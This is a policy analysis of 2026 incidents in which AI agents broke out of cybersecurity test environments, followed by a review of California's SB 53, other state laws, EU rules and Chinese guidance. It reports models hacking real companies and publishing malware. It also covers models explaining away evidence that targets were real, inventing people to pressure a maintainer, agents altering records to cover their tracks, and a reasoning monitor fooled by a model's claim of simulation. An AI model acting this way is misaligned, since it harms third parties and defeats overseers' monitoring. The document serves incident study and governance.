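OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day, when it saw that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company had searched 141,006 test runs.

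An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. In each one, Claude had to hack a fictional target to find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 came across and attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the test's fictional company, gaining access to several hundred rows of data. In another test, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it before the library's security software removed it about an hour later. One of those systems, which belonged to a security firm, leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to get into the firm's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a third company's application, then stopped after identifying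 its target as real.

Anthropic told the victims on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. The earliest break-in dated from April, so at least one of the three organisations may have gone about three months without knowing. These victims had no investigation under way like Hugging Face's, and might never have found out without Anthropic's search.

While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. One of them recorded a fourth break-in, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it going. It tried to give up seven more times, but it also broke into another organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

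Anthropic disclosed this case on 9 September, after a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts. Software first picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that the search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. The result is reassuring, though it depends on how well an Anthropic model can judge the behaviour of other Anthropic models.

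### From a faulty set-up to faulty behaviour

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said Claude had been told it was in a simulation and was arguably reasonable to treat what it found as part of the exercise. By September the company had changed its mind and also blamed two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which led them to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

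The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged that 79 percent of the results pointed to real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged this in its written reasoning for only 1 percent of its actions. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the internet look more real, the model acknowledged more often that it might be, but carried on about as often as before. It dropped that line of attack only when told outright that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of the re-runs.

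Anthropic also retracted most of its positive interpretation of the third case. In July it had welcomed the fact that its newest model stopped on its own. When it replayed that moment and let the model continue for up to ten more actions, the model stopped in only 5.5 percent of replays.

The original explanation was still partly right. Anthropic believes that none of the break-ins would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. Clear instructions also helped. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company's site in about 69 percent of replays, but in only 23 percent when a notice on the system said access was forbidden, and nearly all of that action was limited to reading. The original explanation also came only six days after Anthropic found the incidents. The company says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what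 Claude had written.

### Re-running the break-in

To learn how common such behaviour was, Anthropic built a simulated version of the test. Another AI model played the part of the internet, and the tested model could complete the task only by going outside the permitted systems. The company counted a run as severely harmful if the tested model did any of several things, such as breaking into a third party's system, planting malicious software or deceiving a person.

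Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of 150 runs. The rate was 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models, and 12 percent for Sonnet 5. The gap between Mythos 5 and the two newer models is too large to be chance.

The 82 percent figure is harder to interpret outside the experiment, because the model running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour and most users never give Claude an impossible hacking task. In every harmful run, the tested model had also described its surroundings as at least partly fake, and this time it was correct. Anthropic trusts the comparison between models more than the rates.

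Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave as badly as it did in the experiment, because none of them had combined an impossible hacking task with mixed signs of whether the target was real. Anthropic has since added such a test.

METR is independently investigating all four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and let it see transcripts from other periods and question staff about confidential matters. This is better than the seven-day window OpenAI set, because METR can look for warnings that Anthropic missed. METR (2026) also did an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

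### The British government's own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar accident that July. It was running a hacking exercise with seven models and had given them internet access so they could download tools. The developers' filters against hacking were off. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

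AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two, both in a single run, to GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 percent. In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because somebody was alert.

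Some of the causes were familiar. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. It stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Later that day, AISI cut off all access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons. AISI told the public on 4 August.

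OpenAI had disclosed its own incident four days before AISI's agents first misbehaved. Anthropic had known since 24 July that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test, but neither its announcement nor AISI's mentions a warning to AISI. A private message between testers might have kept Mythos 5 off the open internet that weekend.

OpenAI says two other outside testing partners found that its models had gone beyond the intended limits and reached the public internet. Requiring developers to hand their models to a government or an independent laboratory would therefore not remove the danger of an accident, because it would add another place where one could happen.

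### Who noticed, and how late

| Incident | Began | Developer or tester noticed | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April at the earliest | 24 July | A search after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | Gathering transcripts for METR |
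| AISI's hacking exercise | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about data leaving a machine |

These incidents are a good argument for company programmes. Hugging Face could stop the intruder and list its actions, but only OpenAI had the transcripts that showed what the agents were doing and why. Anthropic discovered break-ins that the victims had missed, and it published evidence against its own first explanation. Nothing suggests that any regulator knew about these incidents before the companies did.

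The companies nevertheless had this evidence for weeks or months before they understood it. Much of the prompting to look for it came from outside each company. Anthropic searched because OpenAI had gone public, and found its fourth case because it had promised METR the transcripts. If a company had kept quiet in July, its victims would have learned of the break-ins later, and its rivals would have taken longer to discover their own cases.

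AISI was much quicker, but it was watching only one exercise, with 122 runs. Four people familiar with OpenAI's methods told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. A state agency that tried to watch all these evaluations from outside would do worse. It would be more useful for the agency to require companies to watch their own systems, warn victims and other testers within a fixed time, and let independent evaluators read the logs.

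### What the companies changed

By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all work on the research model and the models derived from it. It also blocked ExploitGym throughout the company, cut back internet access across its research systems, and put two independent barriers around the riskiest tests. It has begun alignment tests on models it uses only internally, which matters most for models like the one that led this attack.

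Another change deals with the mistake of 27 June, when the alarm worked but staff let the test continue. The most serious alerts now reach someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Many of these alerts will come from monitors that read a model's chain of thought. OpenAI had used such monitors mainly on its staff's coding agents, but is now extending them to training and tests. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

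When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. The model's reasoning kept describing the environment as a simulation, and the monitor, itself an AI model, treated that description as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. But the monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model had written in its reasoning that it was causing harm, so removing the reasoning everywhere would make the monitor miss incidents like that one.

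Anthropic has added monitors that block an action while the test is still running, and they reliably caught the behaviour in all the transcripts it tried them on. It also now sets security requirements for outside partners that run its unreleased models without safeguards. AISI is building similar live monitoring and will require its testers to justify internet access each time.

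## California's SB 53 and other laws that rest on company frameworks

OpenAI voluntarily told the public about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. California, where the company is based, already had a frontier model safety law, SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, but a state official said the law did not require OpenAI to report the incident. SB 53 was the first law of its kind in the United States. It requires the largest developers to write and follow a frontier safety framework, which some of them had already adopted voluntarily. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the EU also relies on frameworks that companies write.

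### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 is a management-based rule. It requires developers to plan for catastrophic risks but lets them decide most of what the plan contains. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in a September 2025 analysis that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many. The fuller duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

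A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's capability thresholds and safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of model weights. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. The company has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and the reasons for the change. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.

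Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES's web page for the law, links to a portal where members of the public can also report incidents. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year.

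The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement about the framework and failing to follow it. The last of these is the biggest change for the big laboratories, because a company that broke its own framework used to risk little more than embarrassment. California now has half of Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, since the state can penalise a company for breaking its own rules but no official has to approve them. The penalty is also small, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the fuller duties.

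### Holding a company to its own words

An early dispute showed how hard SB 53 could be to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that the model had reached the framework's high-risk threshold for hacking. At that threshold, the framework calls for safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the group saw no sign of them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods.

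If the attorney general took such a case to court, a judge would have to work out from OpenAI's own text what the company had promised. This gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, since a precise promise is easier to break. SB 53 also lets them withdraw promises. When Anthropic gave up its pledge to stop training whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, the law required it to explain the change but not to keep the pledge.

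Employees may be the first to know that a company is ignoring its framework. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

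But these protections cover only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer who finds a problem while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also protects only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not protect reports to outside evaluators, which could matter in disputes like the one at OpenAI over Tomek Korbak's contacts with METR.

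### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. The legislature passed his first, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. SB 1047 would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, undergo a yearly audit by an outside firm, and be able to shut a model down.

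OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed the bill. Eight California members of Congress also wrote to Newsom opposing it, calling the dangers "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to very large models, so that objection cannot have been decisive.

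A draft of SB 53 kept the earlier bill's requirement for outside audits. According to a 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the audits would have been yearly and would have started late enough for an auditing industry to grow. The final text only requires companies to describe how they use third parties.

### Did the Hugging Face break-in count?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident.

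| What the law counts | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Tampering with or stealing a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No. The agents took data, credentials and code, and nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | No. The damage was far too small |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
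| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The second row fails only because of scale. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by what the model does, including carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both. But the risk must also involve killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Under this clause, a developer has to report an autonomous cyberattack only after a disaster that would already be widely known.

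The fourth row comes much closer to covering what happened in OpenAI's test. The law exempts deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than KQED's claim that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and nobody had asked the agents to deceive OpenAI. Yet they left one another notes that staff did not understand, and one agent assigned others to alter the records of what they had done.

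This arguably demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk", since agents that can break into companies and cover their tracks would be far more dangerous with a worse goal. One could reply that these agents were chasing a test score and did limited damage. The law doesn't specify how much of an increase is material. Snow gave his view 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, so he may not have seen much of the evidence of deception.

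The gap was partly deliberate. In 2025, Sen. Scott Wiener's office listed major cyberattacks and loss of control among the incidents that an earlier draft would require companies to report. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online guide to the final bill, says late amendments limited the clauses on model weights and loss of control to cases of death or bodily injury.

In this case a legal duty would have sped up disclosure very little. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so the deadline would have been 4 August, and the company disclosed it on 21 July. But the public cannot count on prompt disclosure every time. Mission Local notes that in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which had not been public knowledge until then. KQED points out that California requires a company that has been hacked to disclose the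 breach, but has no similar public disclosure rule for a company whose AI did the hacking.

The 15-day deadline also starts only when the company discovers an incident, and the reporting clause doesn't require companies to look for incidents. Anthropic did not discover a January break-in until August. A wider definition of an incident would not have led to an earlier report unless the law had also required Anthropic to monitor its tests.

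Other parts of SB 53 may still apply to the break-in, regardless of whether the incident clause covers it. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation, and he could ask whether OpenAI followed its own framework.

### Was the narrower law a mistake?

When KQED spoke to Wiener in July, he still thought SB 53 was strong and called it "meaningful and impactful". By September he was telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, and that events had proved its critics wrong. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety bill, also called the veto a mistake. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have put state policy about two years ahead. (Wiener was running for Congress at the time, with hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from Anthropic and OpenAI employees.)

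Wiener is probably right about reporting. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. Such an incident could have been a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, or a critical failure of technical controls. A company could still have disputed whether the risk had increased, but it would have had a harder case to make than under SB 53.

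It is much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The power to shut a model down would have made no difference, because OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June and its staff decided to let it run. Audits might have helped if an auditor had asked what staff do when an alarm goes off during a hacking test. But the auditors would have checked whether OpenAI followed its own safety plan, which in 2026 might not have covered agents leaving notes for one another in a service for installing software.

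Defenders of SB 53 say it was meant to be narrow. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Some limit is reasonable, because developers run huge numbers of tests, and an office that received a report of every failed break-in attempt by an agent would soon have too many to read. However, a rule could leave out failed attempts and still cover successful break-ins at other companies, which were rare enough that Anthropic found only four in its 481 million transcripts.

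Newsom's office added that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local they did not regret doing so. Khanna would rather have a federal institute that regulates reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI asks for a wider law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that might breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. It also wanted stronger security throughout development to stop models from bypassing a company's internal controls.

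Many reports called this a reversal. OpenAI did fight SB 1047, but its record on SB 53 is less clear. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) says the company did not support the bill until Newsom had signed it. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* calls the move a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked for state rules to match federal and international ones but did not name SB 53.

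The proposal would address an important weakness by making developers look for problems before release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI found OpenAI's new enthusiasm for SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed this part because the idea that an unreleased model can be dangerous is still new to many policymakers. However, the wording closely follows the last accident and may miss others. When Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project during the British government's test, it was attacking code that anyone could read, so there may have been no confidential information to compromise.

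OpenAI also had something to gain, though that doesn't make the amendment a bad idea. It was already extending its own monitoring, so a legal duty would have burdened it less than a rival that had not begun. According to The Next Web, Business Insider's Pranav Dixit suggested that OpenAI could also benefit by advertising how good its unreleased models were at hacking and taking credit for slowing them down.

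The request came in the last days of California's legislative session. In November, a Carnegie Endowment report still listed the reporting of serious incidents among the areas the state needed to improve.

### Two bills on auditors

California did pass two laws on outside assessment that September. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to begin selecting and regulating "independent verification organisations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The second requires the agency to open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) adds that auditors may not have a financial interest that would compromise their independence, or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing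 it.

Neither law makes a frontier developer hire an auditor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework. The legislature dropped a more ambitious version. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a state commission that would have written both minimum standards and more demanding ones for auditors to use.

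There is a case for starting with the auditors, because few people can judge a frontier model and an audit requirement introduced too early might produce many worthless certificates. Anthropic argued similarly in 2024 that a testing regime needed years of trial and error. By June 2026 Amodei wanted compulsory outside testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The register might not open until two and a half years after that under California's timetable.

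### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in its final form on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The shorter deadline will help only when an event meets the law's definition of an incident, and New York aligned some of its key definitions with California's.

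The office created by New York's RAISE Act may matter more, because it could ask for extra information without another bill. Large developers will fund it through a levy, which California's law does not have. They must also file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it every two years. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act does not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

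Illinois went further on audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed its AI safety law on 6 July 2026, five days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The law is the first in the country to make large developers pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Whistleblower protection and a duty to file disclosures with the state begin on 1 January 2027, but the rules on frameworks and audits don't apply until 1 January 2028. The first compulsory audits could therefore begin a year before California has to open its register of auditors.

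Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers will run the same models in those states as everywhere else. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market. An audit commissioned for Illinois will cover a company's whole framework, so Illinois's law may improve oversight of Californian companies more than California's own auditor laws do.

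The federal government could still undo these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) quotes Wiener's complaint that the federal government will neither regulate AI nor let the states do so. OpenAI hopes that compatible state laws will eventually become the model for a federal one.

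### The EU's code of practice

The EU takes much the same approach but with a stronger regulator. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

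A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. A company that signs the code's chapter on safety writes its own framework, with its own thresholds, and sends it to the European Commission's AI Office. It must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Before it puts a model on the market, it must send the office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It should also bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when it cannot find qualified ones.

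OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

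The code's incident rules would have suited the Hugging Face case better than California's. A signatory should send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's role, even if nobody has been injured. On that reading, OpenAI should have reported GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack by 25 July. The research model that led the attack is a harder case, because the Act excludes models used only for research before they reach the market.

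Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to ensure that models already on the market before August 2025 comply. As of early December 2026, no fine or withdrawal order under these powers appears to have been made public. Four months is a short time for such a case, and the Commission's investigation of Grok under another law had run for more than ten months without a fine.

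### Relying on what companies know

These laws, unlike China's filing system and the voluntary American scheme, can cover a model before its developer prepares to offer it to outsiders. SB 53 makes developers plan for the dangers of internal use and tell the state what they find. California could impose these requirements just three months after Newsom signed the bill because the leading companies already had frameworks and the state did not have to invent any tests. The law also does not need rewriting when a company changes its methods as its models improve.

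SB 53 defines a catastrophe with far lower figures for casualties and damage than OpenAI's framework does. But it starts from a similar list of dangers and lets each company decide which test results are cause for concern. A company that sets its threshold too high can therefore do something dangerous while following its framework perfectly. Neither the frameworks nor SB 53 covers a teenager's dependence on an AI companion or a fake nude of a stranger.

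The state therefore needs a way to check what companies tell it. In the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while public bodies verify their claims. They see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for better rules later, since acting too early could lock in bad policy and waiting could leave people unprotected. They think much depends on how detailed California expects frameworks to be and how it sorts the incident reports it receives.

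So far California has relied more on trusting companies than on checking what they say. SB 53 does not let officials test models or enter laboratories, and does not require anyone else to do so. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The attorney general can sue over a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but would need evidence that it was misleading. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much access it can take to get such evidence. METR had that access because Anthropic agreed to it.

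Ziosi and colleagues say California must strengthen its system for evaluating models. The state will have to compete for people who can do this work. One contributor to the report has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

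## China's open-weight models and the risk of losing control

The laws in California and the EU rely on companies' own frontier safety frameworks, but by late 2025 no leading Chinese developer had published one. Several Chinese companies also release their best models with open weights, which cannot be withdrawn once released. In July 2026 Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released the weights of Kimi K3, the strongest open model up to then. Two months later TC260, the committee behind China's chatbot tests, issued voluntary guidance warning developers about models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments.

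### How capable Kimi K3 is

Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranked the model behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ahead of the others Moonshot tested. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own tests of models, also put K3 behind those two. It scored K3 at 57, about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51.

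In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi estimated that Moonshot's model was at least four months behind the best closed models, and more likely six. Moonshot had run its benchmarks at maximum effort, and Zvi expected K3 to do somewhat worse in practical work.

Other Chinese developers are close behind. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026), a November study of how models reason, lists K3 at 157.4 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and the best models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba at 155.1 to 155.6. A rule written for K3 alone would therefore soon miss most of the problem.

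### What outside testers found

The British and American government testers, AISI and CAISI, examined K3's hacking ability together and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test in which models had to exploit 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target. The strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

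The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models managed six and seven.

One success in ten is a very rough measure, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. If it is 10 percent, someone who attacked ten such networks would have a 65 percent chance of taking over at least one (1 − 0.9^10). Real networks should be harder to take over, because the simulated one had no defenders and K3 faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

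The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have safeguards on. A criminal might therefore get more practical help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

AISI and CAISI finished in time to inform a decision about the weights, but neither could make that decision. Zvi notes that Moonshot did not submit K3 to the White House's voluntary 30-day review. Even if it had, the result might well have been the same, since K3 was clearly weaker at hacking than models already on sale.

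In August a report that K3 had escaped from a British government sandbox attracted more attention. An American company called Frontier Security ran the test, using sandbox software that AISI gives away (Insurance Journal, 2026), though some news stories gave the impression that AISI had found the escape itself. K3 got out but did not try to break into anyone else's systems. AISI said that the software had no inherent vulnerability, that the problem came from how Frontier had configured it, and that the company had offered no evidence for its claims.

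This evidence is much weaker than what OpenAI and Anthropic published about their own models that summer. A model that leaves a badly configured sandbox has still done something its testers did not intend, but outsiders cannot tell how difficult it was to get out without seeing the logs.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's own service, which had a filter and reasoning switched on, with the published weights on another company's computers, which had neither. The results differed between the two set-ups, so a safety score for Moonshot's service may be a poor guide to the safety of a downloaded copy. The small audit also found that K3 nearly always recognised that it was being tested, so good behaviour in the tests is only weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

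### What Moonshot disclosed

Moonshot's launch post lists three limitations, one of which, "excessive proactiveness", bears on safety. Because the company trained K3 with an emphasis on long, difficult tasks, the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when it meets a small problem or an unclear request. Moonshot advises anyone who needs firm boundaries to write them into the model's instructions. OpenAI had also trained the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face to be persistent, so the warning is useful, but it leaves prevention to the user.

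Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives results for more than 40 benchmarks of coding, office work, vision and other skills. None is a dedicated test of whether K3 would help someone build a weapon, deceive its developers or evade control. Moonshot also published a technical report with the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The company may have run safety tests that it did not mention in the launch post or the model card.

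Moonshot said in the launch post that, late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Moonshot was thus using an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research, as Anthropic does, but there is no METR report on how much difference this made.

### The service and the weights

China's 2023 rules for generative AI require a filing for Moonshot's chatbot. New versions seldom get their own filing, so K3 may have launched under the filing for an earlier Kimi model.

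Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that releasing a model's weights alone may not clearly count as providing a service to the public, which is what triggers most of the duties. Regulators can still inspect the training data and algorithms behind Moonshot's public service. But a developer that released weights and ran no service in China might not have to file anything.

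A company that offers K3 to the Chinese public from its own computers would have its own duties under the Chinese rules, but a company doing the same in Brazil would not. A criminal who downloads the weights is unlikely to make the required filings, and the download does not include the filters that Moonshot runs around its service.

EU and California law may reach further in theory. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters at a time, so it would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens and California's threshold of 10^26 after about 160 trillion. Developers now often train large models on tens of trillions of tokens, so K3 is probably above the EU's threshold and below California's. Zvi presumes that Moonshot will not comply with either law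 and that neither government will act for now.

In June, the US Commerce Department got Fable 5 taken offline within five hours because Anthropic controlled every copy. Moonshot could not have taken K3 offline after 27 July, even if ordered to, because it no longer controlled every copy.

### How Chinese guidance came to name frontier risks

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. Reuters reported, in The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, that this was the first Chinese framework of its kind to explicitly describe a future loss of control. The committee wrote that nobody could rule out an AI obtaining resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control.

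Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added principles for grading risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) explains. TC260 now also described a sudden leap in intelligence that might come before an AI system tries to gain power, and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said this principle concerned risks to human survival.

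By then, China's emergency planning also included loss of control. Zhang and colleagues note that the national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A TC260 guide from that September sorts AI incidents into four levels of severity and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. In October 2025 legislators amended the Cybersecurity Law, which is binding, to cover monitoring and assessing AI risks, but only in broad terms.

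While TC260 was saying more about frontier risks in its guidance, it dropped its earlier advice on deception and self-copying from the 2025 national standard, which sets the tests that companies prepare for and must pass.

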